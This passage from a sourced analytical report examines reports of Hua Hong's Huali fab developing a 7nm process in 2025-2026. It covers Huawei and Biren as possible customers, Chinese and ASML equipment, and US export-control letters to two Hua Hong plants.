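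Biren's sales therefore can't be used as evidence about Huali. Revenue rose from 59 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 1,236 million yuan (about $180 million) in the first half of 2026, but the growth came from existing products. Biren Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), published on 28 August, reported that the next generation was still progressing "toward launch and production".

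The same announcement contains the best hint of a new supply deal. Biren wrote that it had "secured ample capacity across key segments of the industry chain" for the new products. Its prepayments for inventories and services had also more than tripled in six months, from about 465 million to 1,534 million yuan. Biren may have used some of that money to reserve wafers at Huali, but it may equally have paid SMIC, or suppliers of memory and packaging, which were also scarce.

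If Biren does want to use both foundries, the cost will depend heavily on how similar their processes are. A chip laid out for one foundry's process normally needs extensive redesign for another's. If Huali is using SMIC's process under licence, Biren might be able to reuse much of its design work, which would make a second source far cheaper.

### Evidence from before and after the report

Reuters wrote that nobody had previously reported Hua Hong's 7nm process, but a related story had already linked the company to advanced chips. On 25 February, three weeks earlier, Nikkei's sources described a Chinese plan to raise output of 7nm and 5nm-class chips from fewer than 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) summarised the story and named SMIC and Hua Hong as the companies driving the expansion.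 This makes it more likely that Hua Hong had a 7nm project, because a different news organisation had connected it to the same effort, but it does not show that the company had a working process.

The strongest later support came from the US government. On 28 April Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had told several toolmakers to stop certain shipments to two Hua Hong facilities. Two people told her that US officials believed the facilities "may make China's most sophisticated chips". The officials probably had more evidence than a news story, because they can draw on intelligence and on what American suppliers know about their customers, and because they were restricting the sales of large American companies. But the order came only five weeks after the March report, which may have prompted it. "May make" could also describe a plant that is only preparing to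 produce such chips.

In June, Ahmad and Wagner described SMIC's licensing to Huali as fact. If they had their own source, this would be a third line of evidence. But they may have relied on the March report, and it is hard to give their account much weight without knowing their source.

Neither Hua Hong nor Huawei appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the project by early December 2026. The lack of a denial became slightly stronger evidence for the project after April, because by then Hua Hong was plausibly losing access to American equipment over the story and would have had a reason to object if it were false. But Hua Hong might also have decided that Washington would not believe a denial, so this is weak support at best.

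The latest results from Hua Hong Semiconductor, the listed company, also add little support for the 7nm claim. In November, *Hua Hong Grace eyes silicon photonics expansion* (Li, 2026) reported record third-quarter revenue and plans to expand in power-management chips and silicon photonics, which uses light to carry data. Both are typical of the speciality work the company has always done, and neither needs a 7nm process.

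Doubts about SMIC's 7nm capability faded once TechInsights could take apart products containing its chips. No comparable teardown of a Huali 7nm chip appears to exist. Someone would first have to sell a product containing one, and Biren's next generation of chips had not reached production by the end of August.

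## 2025 to 2026: what Huawei brings to Hua Hong and what it gains

Reuters named only Biren as a customer in March, but Huawei could use far more of Huali's planned capacity. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reported that in September 2025 SMIC was making all of Huawei's high-volume chips, both Ascend AI processors and Kirin phone processors. A second foundry would give Huawei more wafers and some protection if SMIC ran into trouble.

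### Huawei's dependence on SMIC

Huawei's AI chips and phone chips compete for the same SMIC wafers. At one point, demand for the Ascend 910B was so strong that Huawei limited production of a phone processor to make room for it, according to *Competition Heats Up in AI Chips*, which summarises a Reuters report. In 2025, however, Patel and colleagues found that Ascend dies took up a fairly small share of SMIC's capacity, because the smaller phone dies made more business sense.

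It is unclear how badly Huawei needs more wafers, because estimates of SMIC's capacity differ widely. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, and thought 20,000 at most would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. But a Nikkei story summarised by TrendForce put China's entire output of such chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. If the higher estimate is right, SMIC has spare capacity and a second foundry is mainly insurance, but if the lower one is right, Ascend chips alone could use up SMIC's entire output at these nodes. The estimates may differ partly because a line's output can be well below its capacity.

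Huawei will probably need more silicon per chip. It wants the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to have four times the performance of the 950, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only 20 per cent denser. If nothing else improved, each 970 would need 3.3 times as much logic silicon as a 950. Huawei also now expects the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026). Epoch AI expects the memory shortage that now limits Huawei's output to ease by 2028.

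The 2020 rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC would apply to Hua Hong too, so Hua Hong would need a US licence to make Huawei's chips. The rule hasn't stopped SMIC from supplying Huawei, but it gives Washington another reason to act against any foundry that does.

### The end of the TSMC stock

Huawei depended less on SMIC in 2024 and 2025 because it had a stock of dies from TSMC. According to Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, it got past TSMC's weak customer checks by ordering through other Chinese companies, including Bitmain and Sophgo. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which published both that article and the 2025 one, in 2024 called the TSMC supply relatively small compared with SMIC's production. But by September 2025 it thought Huawei had received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls, and that Ascend production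 would have been much lower without them.

A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's internal projections for 2025 and 2026 included dies it already had in inventory, according to people quoted in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

A stock of 2.9 million dies would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, which use two each. A wafer holds about 80 dies of this size. If 40 per cent of them worked (an assumed figure), SMIC would have to process about 90,000 wafers to replace the stock, or 7,500 a month for a year. That monthly rate is probably more than Huali plans to run at first.

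In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out within nine months, and in Epoch AI's model Huawei uses up the rest in 2026. The Ascend 950's smaller dies are better suited to production without that stock. Epoch AI expects its successor, the 960, to stay on SMIC's N+3, and doesn't mention Hua Hong as a maker of either chip.

### The planned move from SMIC

The only direct report that Huawei intends to use Hua Hong for its own AI chips came on 28 April 2026, when Freifeld wrote, citing "other sources", that Huawei was planning to move part of its AI chip production there from SMIC. She did not say how many sources she had, which chip would move or when. Neither Huawei nor SMIC responded to her questions.

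As of early December, there appear to be no reports that Huawei has made the move. A July TechRadar article, *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* (2026), described Huawei as still relying on SMIC for its processors. In September, Ma surveyed recent Chinese chip advances for the state-run Global Times and covered Huawei's roadmap at some length without mentioning Hua Hong.

This silence is only weak evidence that the plan has failed. Huali's line was not due to reach its initial capacity until the end of 2026, and both companies had good reasons to keep any production secret. But the plan may have changed, since the US government had ordered suppliers to stop equipment shipments the week before Freifeld's report.

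If Huawei is short of wafers, it would be more likely to keep its SMIC orders and add new ones at Hua Hong than to move them. Which chips it could order there would depend on the process. A process like SMIC's N+2 would suit the older 910 family, while the 950 needs something like N+3. Reuters described Huali's process only as 7nm.

### What Huawei could contribute to the process

The March Reuters story did not describe Huawei's work with Hua Hong, but a customer can help a foundry develop a process in several ways:

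| Contribution | What Huali would get | Evidence in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | People who have worked on similar problems | Inference |
| Process recipes | Machine settings, such as the gases, pressure, power and time for an etch | Inference |
| Test designs | Patterns that reveal which shapes fail to print or conduct | Inference |
| Tools | Chinese machines and help with tuning them | One source reported support from Huawei-backed SiCarrier |
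| Guaranteed orders | Income to justify the investment, and wafers to learn from | Sources reported a plan to move production, but no guarantee |

Most chip designers leave manufacturing to the foundry, so they would rarely contribute recipes. Huawei probably knows more about manufacturing than most. Patel and colleagues say it collaborates with SMIC on process technology. TrendForce reports that Nikkei's sources called PengXinWei (PXW), a Shenzhen chipmaker, a key base for Huawei's chip research and pilot production. Huawei could use what it learned there to help Huali rule out recipes that don't work. But some of its knowledge presumably belongs to SMIC, and Huawei might not be free to share it.

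The argument that Huawei shares engineers with Hua Hong relies on reports about other companies. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi*, which retells a Financial Times investigation, cites industry experts who say Huawei supports SiCarrier and the memory-chip maker SwaySure with investment, staff and technology. Huawei denies links to both. Even if the experts are right, Huawei may have a different arrangement with Hua Hong, an established foundry with its own process engineers.

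A chip designer would more naturally contribute test designs. A test chip might repeat the same wire at dozens of slightly different spacings, so engineers can see where neighbouring wires start to touch. Huawei also has several years of data on which parts of its chips fail at SMIC, and could design tests for those parts.

Huawei's most valuable contribution may be its orders. A line for 3,000 wafers a month would need about $480 million of equipment at the cost Gartner estimated in 2016, and Huali would take a large risk by spending that without a major customer. Huawei could also accept the low yields of a new line more easily than Biren could, because Huawei has more money and few alternatives. The wafers it bought would help Huali find defects and raise the yield.

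### Moving a design between foundries

Even with a working process at Huali, Huawei could not use its SMIC files there unchanged. When Huawei began shifting production from TSMC to SMIC, its subsidiary HiSilicon started telling engineers in late 2019 to design for SMIC, according to a Reuters source cited in TechNode's *Huawei shifts chip production away from Taiwan firms in favor of mainland* (2020).

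Designers usually have to redo a chip's layout when they move it to another manufacturing process, though the description of what the chip computes can stay the same. The layout has to follow the foundry's design rules, which set the permitted widths, spacings and positions of every shape. For example, a row of 1,000 gates is 63 micrometres long on SMIC's N+2 process and 57 on its N+3, and the rows are closer together on N+3. Moving a chip between even these two processes therefore means placing its cells again and rerouting the wires.

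They also need a new cell library, a catalogue of small, ready-made circuits with measurements of each one's speed and power use at different voltages and temperatures. The on-chip memory and the circuits that connect to external memory also need new versions. Engineers then check that every signal still arrives within one tick of the chip's clock. A slightly slower transistor or a more resistive wire can make a signal late, and the engineers then have to run the chip at a lower speed or change the design.

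Next, the second foundry normally makes a new set of masks, even for an identical layout. A foundry deliberately distorts the patterns on its masks so that they print correctly, and it calibrates those distortions to its own machines. Finally, the designer has to requalify the chip by testing prototypes at high and low temperatures, running some for weeks to expose early failures, and repeating much of this once the dies are packaged with memory.

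Both TSMC and SMIC have made dies for Huawei's Ascend 910 family. The gates on TSMC's 7nm process are closer together than those on SMIC's N+2, so Huawei must have produced a separate layout for each foundry. It clearly has the engineers to do this again for Hua Hong, but they would have less time for new chips.

A Huali process closely modelled on SMIC's, perhaps under the licence that Ahmad and Wagner describe, would save much of this work. If the design rules and the transistors' behaviour matched, Huawei could keep its layout and cell library, and would mainly need new masks and requalification. Matching the dimensions would not be enough, because different etching machines, for example, might give Huali's fins a slightly different shape and its transistors a different speed. Huawei would then have to check the timing again and perhaps redesign the slowest parts.

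### Other plants linked to Huawei

Other foundries besides Hua Hong could also reduce Huawei's dependence on SMIC. Since at least 2023 there have been reports that Huawei is behind a network of chip plants owned by other companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, counted five, including PXW, SwaySure and the memory maker JHICC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*. eeNews Europe's *Huawei reportedly building secret fab network* reports that the association estimated Huawei had received $30 billion in state funding for chip production, and that a former Huawei executive runs PXW.

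In July 2026 TechRadar repeated a claim by the trade publication Blocks & Files that Huawei had effective control over at least 11 plants. The count dates from at least May 2025, when Tsai and Li, in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, attributed it to South Korean media that had relied on unnamed people in the industry. One of those people said even factory employees talked about Huawei running the plants, which could reflect real knowledge or just a widely shared rumour.

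Some details in Tsai and Li's article are doubtful. It attributes nine plants to three companies and three more to SwaySure, which already makes 12. It also lists at least five of the plants as capable of sub-7nm production, including sites run by PXW and SwaySure. But SwaySure makes memory, and the Financial Times described PXW as a maker of older logic chips, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025).

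The ownership evidence is also mixed. Tsai and Li write that a Shenzhen city investment company wholly owns the Shenzhen chipmakers, but they also cite a Bloomberg report that Huawei had invested in three of them. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala published a corporate family tree and concluded that Huawei controls firms throughout the supply chain. They estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024. They also used satellite images to show that Pengjin, which was not on the Entity List at the time, was building a clean room across the street from PXW, which was on the list. The location would make it easy to share restricted equipment, but the images cannot show that anyone did.

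The US government has given some support to the idea of a network. When the Bureau of Industry and Security put SiCarrier on the Entity List in December 2024, it also added SwaySure, Si'En and several other companies because they posed a "significant risk of contributing to the efforts of Huawei". At the same time it tightened the controls on PXW and JHICC, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). TechRadar inferred from the listings that American investigators had concluded the companies function as one network. The rule doesn't establish this, because a company can help Huawei without Huawei owning or running it.

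Huawei has rejected reports that it operates a network of state-backed plants, as *China's Memory Manufacturing Push* notes. In 2025 it also told the Financial Times that it had no plans for its own plants, according to The Standard's *News of SMIC's bid to double 7 nm chip production*. That statement could be true even if Huawei directs work at plants that city governments own. There is good evidence that Huawei cooperates closely with several of these companies, but it is much less certain that they are under common control.

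None of these lists includes Hua Hong, and Nikkei's sources treated it separately from the "Huawei-linked chipmakers". Hua Hong is also the Shanghai government's foundry group and was in business long before US sanctions, whereas SwaySure, for example, dates from 2022. So Huawei's collaboration with Hua Hong is not evidence that Huawei controls it.

If the other plants succeed, Huawei may not need Hua Hong much. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that three plants dedicated to Huawei would open by the end of 2026 and could together make a larger number of advanced chips than SMIC did at the time. But it had also reported that Huawei's first 7nm line in Shenzhen would depend heavily on untested Chinese equipment and take at least a year to become fully operational. Fab 6 already had a clean room, working machines and engineers who had built fin transistors, so Huawei may have seen it as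 a faster way to get more wafers.

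## The machines behind the 7nm line, 2025 to 2026

According to *Huali lifts China's chipmaking capacity* (Shi, 2018), Huali installed the first lithography machine on its new 300 mm line in Shanghai in May 2018. It was an NXT:1980Di immersion machine from the Dutch company ASML. The date suggests that the line was Fab 6, which opened five months later. The 1980Di was then the most advanced immersion machine on the Chinese market, and with multipatterning it can pattern 7nm chips.

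In March 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese suppliers had supported the 7nm research, but not that the line was built with Chinese equipment. One of those suppliers, SiCarrier, tested its equipment in 2025 at a facility in Shenzhen, more than 1,000 km from Fab 6. The tests may have been a step towards putting SiCarrier machines into the plant, but they do not show that any are there. heise online suggested that Hua Hong might be using older ASML machines, since China's own were suitable only for 28nm. Huali probably relies on foreign machines for lithography and the hardest of the other steps, and uses Chinese ones where they are good enough.

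### Chinese and foreign tools at each step

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the American think tank IAPS. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, from a 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, estimates that five companies supply 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Among Chinese suppliers, Naura has the broadest range, AMEC concentrates on etching and some kinds of deposition, and ACM Research specialises in cleaning, according to Ling's *China semiconductor crisis breeds opportunity* (2025).

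| Step | Foreign leaders | Chinese suppliers | Public evidence for the Chinese tools at 7nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | SMEE, Yuliangsheng, Aishengna | SMIC is testing a 28nm-class machine |
| Deposition (adding thin films) | Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron | Naura, AMEC, SiCarrier | Little |
| Etching | Lam, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | AMEC, Naura, SiCarrier | The best of any step |
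| Cleaning | Tokyo Electron, Lam | ACM Research, Naura | Indirect |
| Ion implantation (firing charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts) | Applied Materials, Axcelis | Kingstone, CETC | None |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials | SiCarrier and smaller firms | Little |

Etching is the most encouraging step for Huali. AMEC has said for years that a leading foreign chipmaker, widely taken to be TSMC, uses its etching machines at 7nm and below. TSMC had no political reason to buy Chinese machines, so it presumably bought them because they were good enough. But chipmakers approve an etching machine for particular steps, so AMEC's success in a few does not mean it could supply every etch in a 7nm process.

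The evidence for cleaning machines is weaker. The Select Committee cited reports that a chipmaker with operations in the United States had bought ACM Research's machines and certified them for its production line, but the committee did not name the process. Deposition matters more at 7nm than at 28nm because multipatterning needs very even spacers. No Chinese supplier appears to have published figures on how even its films are in production.

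Inspection may be the most awkward gap. KLA and its rivals make the machines that find stray particles, malformed lines and misaligned layers. A fab with poor inspection can still run wafers, but its engineers take longer to work out why dies fail, and a new process improves only as fast as they find the causes.

Chinese chipmakers also depend on foreign materials. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the light-sensitive resist that immersion machines need, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Resist also spoils with age, so a fab cannot stockpile enough to last many years.

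Estimates of the domestic share of China's equipment purchases are low. The Select Committee gives 14 per cent for 2023, up from 6 per cent in 2020. TechInsights put it at 11.3 per cent in 2024, according to a 2025 Reuters article on SiCarrier by Pan, Zhu and colleagues. The two estimates probably measure different things, so the share may not have fallen. Both cover the whole country, where most new equipment goes into plants for older chips and memory, so the share on Huali's 7nm line could be well above or below the national average. Because lithography machines are expensive, a line could use Chinese machines for most of its etching and cleaning steps and still be mostly foreign by value.

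### SiCarrier

SiCarrier is the only equipment supplier that Reuters linked by name to the 7nm project. Pan and colleagues write that it was founded in 2021 and belongs to the Shenzhen city government. Its main investor is Shenzhen Major Investment Group, a state-backed fund that also supports the chipmakers PXW and SwaySure, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's SiCarrier challenges U.S. and EU with full spectrum of chipmaking equipment*.

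Industry executives told Pan and colleagues that SiCarrier grew out of a Huawei unit that made chip tools. One source said Huawei had seconded several people from HiSilicon to SiCarrier. SiCarrier's technology chief, Dai Jun, also sat on SMIC's board and was a supervisor of a national chip investment fund, according to a Chinese newspaper report summarised by TrendForce. Huawei told Reuters it was not affiliated with SiCarrier. That may be true of ownership, but it is hard to reconcile with the reported secondments unless "affiliated" is meant narrowly.

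The company was almost unknown until March 2025, when it brought a catalogue of 30 machines to the Semicon China trade fair. TrendForce lists five product lines, each named after a mountain: one for growing crystalline layers, one for etching and three for different kinds of deposition. Visitors to the fair saw no lithography machines. Two sources told Pan and colleagues that most of the range was still in development, and analysts at the broker Bernstein doubted that such a young company could have finished testing such complicated machines.

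These doubts date from the year Huali began its 7nm research, so SiCarrier's "support" may have consisted largely of trials. A fab can run a few wafers through a new etching machine, compare them with wafers from its foreign machine, and keep using the foreign one until the results match. Such trials would give Huali a possible replacement supplier and SiCarrier the production experience it lacked.

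SiCarrier had trouble getting that experience elsewhere. Three sources told Pan and colleagues that some foundries were reluctant to use its machines because they feared Huawei would learn their process settings. Huali has less reason to worry at 7nm because Huawei is reportedly already helping with the process.

SiCarrier is also known for a patent, published in 2023, on making 5nm-class patterns with DUV machines. News reports often call the method self-aligned quadruple patterning. *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, by chentfred, says it differs slightly from the classical version, in which the second set of spacers forms directly on lines defined by the first. A patent does not show that a process works in a factory, and Huali would not need this one, because TSMC made its first 7nm chips with ordinary double and quadruple patterning. Pan and colleagues' review of 92 SiCarrier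 patents is a better guide to the company's plans. The patents cover etching, deposition, measurement and parts for DUV lithography machines, a wider range than Naura or AMEC had attempted.

The US added SiCarrier to its Entity List in December 2024, which makes it harder for the company to get American components but does not stop Huali from buying SiCarrier's machines. In 2025 the Shenzhen government was trying to raise $2.8 billion by selling about a quarter of a SiCarrier unit. One source said the unit did not include the lithography business.

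### ASML's immersion machines in China

ASML makes about 90 per cent of the world's immersion machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), which estimates that China has several hundred of them. It also uses Chinese companies' 70 per cent share of ASML's immersion sales to estimate that they bought about 90 of the 129 machines ASML shipped in 2024. The Select Committee, which had information from ASML, wrote only that China bought a majority, which would be at least 65.

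Most of the machines sold in 2024 belonged to the NXT:1980 series, which can expose 275 to 330 wafers an hour. The American Enterprise Institute calculated that the roughly 90 machines could support several million 7nm wafers. This is a very high upper limit, because it assumes the machines run every hour of the year and leaves out the memory and 28nm chips that most of them make.

By a similar calculation, Huali would need about three lithography machines to run 3,000 wafers a month at 7nm. If each wafer takes 80 lithography passes, roughly Gartner's figure for 7nm without EUV, that makes 240,000 passes a month. A machine that exposes 275 wafers an hour and is busy half the time completes about 100,000. Huali may need fewer of these machines, because older and cheaper ones can print the coarser layers. Fab 6 probably had several immersion machines already, since its planned capacity was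 40,000 wafers a month at 28nm and below. Huali could therefore have started a small 7nm line without buying another scanner, although this would take machine time away from its existing customers.

Precision limits Chinese fabs more than the number of machines does, because ASML cannot sell China its most accurate immersion machines. The fabs have spent two years improving their existing machines with upgrades from unofficial suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*. The US government tried to slow this in December 2024 by restricting software that can adapt older machines for multipatterning.

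### Licences and servicing

The restrictions on immersion machines tightened model by model:

| ASML machines | Position |
|---|---|
| NXT:1970i and 1980i | US limits for certain advanced plants from late 2023; Dutch licence needed from 7 September 2024 |
| NXT:2000i and later | Dutch licence needed since 2023; ASML told Chinese customers not to expect licences for its most advanced DUV machines after 1 January 2024 |
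| All EUV machines | No exports to China since 2019 |

The Dutch government also partly revoked a licence for two newer models, the NXT:2050i and 2100i, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

Exports of the 1970i and 1980i required a licence but were not banned. When the Dutch took over this licensing from the United States, ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called it a technical change with no expected effect on the company's finances. The Select Committee complained that Chinese companies not named in the restrictions could still buy these older immersion machines. Huali was not on the Entity List, so it could probably still buy a 1980i in 2025.

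Machines already in a fab also depend on outside help. An immersion machine needs specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this on site, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Parts of the light source wear out, and the alignment drifts if nobody corrects it. A fab might tolerate some drift at 28nm, but at 7nm it would soon lose dies.

The Dutch government can restrict this help too. Reuters' *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says* (2024) reported that ASML needed a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for controlled machines it had already sold. Since September 2024, those machines have included the 1980Di, the model Huali installed in 2018. Nothing public shows whether ASML has such a licence for Fab 6. Techzine's *ASML expands in China, but Huawei emerges as EUV challenger* reported that ASML maintains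 DUV machines in China and planned a facility there for that work.

The think tank CNAS (2025) urged the United States to get allied companies to stop maintaining immersion machines in China. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would ban exports of all immersion machines to China and further restrict servicing (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). In late November it was still a proposal, and the Netherlands was resisting it (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*). A ban on servicing would probably matter more for the 7nm line than a ban on new machines, because the line needs so few machines to make a few thousand wafers a month.

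### How much China has stockpiled

Chinese companies bought heavily while they still could. The Select Committee found that they spent $38 billion with the five big toolmakers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. China's share of ASML's revenue then fell from over a third in 2024 to about 16 per cent in the first half of 2026. Earlier stockpiling could explain the fall, but so could tighter controls and strong demand from other countries.

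There is some direct evidence of a reserve. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC reportedly have enough ASML machines to keep expanding for several years, according to Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*. IAPS notes that Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to obtain ASML immersion machines. Nobody has published a comparable account of Hua Hong's machines. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) found that equipment imports were increasingly going to Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing, but SMIC also has plants in Shanghai, so this is only weak evidence of deliveries to Fab 6.

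A claim that China had a three-year buffer of foreign tools and parts circulated in September 2026. The study behind the number is hard to identify, which makes the number hard to interpret. Three years could be how long existing lines would run without new parts, or how long chipmakers could keep adding capacity from machines in storage. Stored etching machines would not help a fab whose lithography machine had stopped for lack of a laser part, and how long the line ran would depend on the parts that wear out fastest.

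### The Chinese immersion machine

A Chinese scanner would eventually solve the problem of parts and licences, and three newsrooms have reported on one. Van Gerven's *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (2025) cites a September 2025 Financial Times report that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. The Information and Reuters published their reports in July 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) carries the Reuters story and summarises The Information's. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) describes a second Financial Times report, from September.

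| Date | Original report | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Financial Times | SMIC is testing a 28nm-class machine from Yuliangsheng |
| 27 July 2026 | The Information | A state-backed Shanghai company plans about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027; Hua Hong is among the customers |
| 29 July 2026 | Reuters | The company is Shanghai Aishengna; it has begun "mass-producing" |
| September 2026 | Financial Times | Yuliangsheng is to produce 12 machines by the end of 2026 |

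The phrase "mass production" comes from one unnamed Reuters source, who also said the Chinese machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. "First deliveries" would be a better description of five machines a year, given that ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026.

Aishengna and Yuliangsheng are probably part of the same effort. Aishengna is a state-owned company set up in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). It shares an address with Yuliangsheng and, according to the Reuters source, has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and from SMEE, China's longest-established lithography company. The counts of five and 12 machines may therefore overlap. The higher figure might include prototypes or unfinished machines, or the target might have risen over the summer. SMEE also reportedly said in spring 2026 that its own 28nm immersion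 machine was in the last stage of customer testing, and this could be the same design or a different one.

*China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yuliangsheng was spun out of SiCarrier. Bernstein's Lin Qingyuan told the Financial Times that Huawei was playing a "project management role" in the whole effort, and Huawei has invested in several of the suppliers. Huawei is thus connected to both the 7nm process at Huali and the machine that might one day replace ASML's machines there.

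Most of the scanner's parts are Chinese, but some of the hardest to make are not. Sources told the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng used projection lenses from Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's optics. Zeiss said it sold lithography optics only to ASML, and industry sources suggested that the lenses could have come from the second-hand market. If they came from old ASML machines, each new Chinese scanner would use up an existing one, and China could not build many this way. Huawei-backed funds have invested in a Chinese lens maker, Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, and Huawei's investment arm has backed RSLaser, which makes light sources. Tom's Hardware reports that some critical parts still come from Japan and that delays at Chinese suppliers held back output in 2026.

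A direct comparison with ASML is impossible, because neither Yuliangsheng nor Aishengna appears to have published figures for overlay or throughput:

| | ASML immersion machines | Chinese immersion machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 275 to 330 (NXT:1980 series) | Not published |
| Overlay error | 1 nm for the best; 1.5 nm is the export limit for China | Not published |
| Process class | 7nm and below with multipatterning | 28nm, with 7nm as a goal |

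All About Industries' *China plans delivery of five own DUV lithography machines this year* also concluded that outsiders could not yet judge whether the machines met a factory's requirements. Techzine cites an estimate by the bank UBS that Chinese lithography is about where ASML was in 2004. That comparison is misleading, because Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* applies the estimate to EUV machines, which are different from DUV machines and at a much earlier stage.

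A scanner that passes every test at 28nm could still be useless for the critical layers at 7nm, which need more accurate alignment. With the right wavelength and lens, a scanner can print the coarse starting pattern for a 7nm layer, which is why press reports say that multipatterning could stretch the "28nm" machine to 7nm. The finest wiring in a 28nm process has lines about 45 nm wide, so by the usual rule of 30 per cent of line width, the fab can tolerate an overlay error of about 13 nm. At 7nm, the lines are 20 nm wide and the tolerance is 6 nm. The scanner's own error must be smaller than that because etching and film stress also shift the pattern.

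The Information's sources expected deliveries in 2026 to SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong Semiconductor. If about five machines are split among the three customers, Hua Hong might get one or two. The Information did not say which Hua Hong plant would receive them, and most of the company's plants are not involved in 7nm work. No outlet appears to have confirmed a delivery to Hua Hong by early December.

In September the Financial Times reported that chipmakers were testing the machine on simpler chips and still relied on ASML for production. If one reaches Fab 6, it will probably print 28nm wafers for its first few months, while the ASML machines are used for the 7nm work.

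## April 2026 onward: the United States stops equipment shipments to two Hua Hong plants

In the week of 20 April 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered at least a handful of suppliers to halt certain shipments to two Hua Hong plants. The department did not announce the order, which Freifeld revealed for Reuters on 28 April. She cited two unnamed people who believed that the three big American toolmakers, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, were among the companies that received it.

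The department declined to comment, and none of the three companies immediately responded. KLA came close to confirming the story a day later. When an analyst on its results call asked about a letter on export restrictions, executives said they were still reviewing it, according to MarketBeat's *KLA Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. This automated summary calls the restrictions "Huawei-related", perhaps because the software mistranscribed "Hua Hong" or because the analyst had Huawei's role in mind. Given the timing, the question was very likely about the Hua Hong letter.

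### The two plants and the goods

The two plants were Fab 6, where Huali was preparing its 7nm line, and Fab 8a, which does not appear on Huali's website. Freifeld's sources believed Fab 8a was still under construction. Its planned capacity and process do not seem to be public. US officials suspected that both plants might make China's most advanced chips, so they presumably expected Fab 8a to do more than add 28nm capacity.

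The letters probably threaten Fab 8a more than Fab 6. Fab 8a is new and needs a full set of machines, while Fab 6 has been running since 2018 and could start a small 7nm line largely with equipment it already had. Huali may also have received many of the extra machines for that line by late April, since it was due to reach its initial capacity by the end of the year.

Which goods the letters cover is less clear. Freifeld's sources mentioned "tools and other materials", which could include spare parts. Spare parts may matter more to Fab 6 than new machines, because the plasma inside an etching machine gradually wears away parts of the chamber. Services are also a large part of the American toolmaker KLA's business, making up 23 per cent of its revenue in the March quarter. If the letters stop parts and servicing, they could eventually disrupt Fab 6's ordinary 28nm production too.

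Freifeld also wrote that the letters aimed to prevent shipments to Huali, without saying whether this meant the whole company. If it did, the restriction would also cut off Huali's Fab 5, which makes only older chips and is not one of the two named plants.

### How an is-informed letter works

Before April, American companies could sell Fab 6 most tools without a licence, because the published rules depend on what a supplier knows and the plant officially made only older chips. In an is-informed letter, the department tells a company that shipments to a particular customer or plant carry an unacceptable risk. The company can then no longer claim ignorance, and it needs a licence for the goods the letter describes.

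This suits a plant like Fab 6, because outsiders find it hard to tell which factories make advanced chips. The officials don't have to publish their evidence, and they don't have to wait until the plant is producing. The table compares the letters with the other two ways in which the United States could restrict Hua Hong:

| | Is-informed letter | Published equipment rule | Entity List entry |
|---|---|---|---|
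| Who must obey it | Companies that receive one | All suppliers of goods under US jurisdiction | All suppliers of goods under US jurisdiction |
| What creates the licence requirement | The letter itself | Mainly what the supplier knows about the plant | The customer's name |
| Who can read it | The recipients | Anyone | Anyone |
| Fab 6 in early December 2026 | Apparently still covered | Covered if it produces advanced chips | No sign of a listing |

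A letter imposes a licence requirement, not a ban, so Lam could still apply to sell Fab 6 a machine. This may make little difference, since officials apply a presumption of denial to advanced Chinese-owned plants. But the government can quietly loosen the restriction by granting licences if it wants something from Beijing in return.

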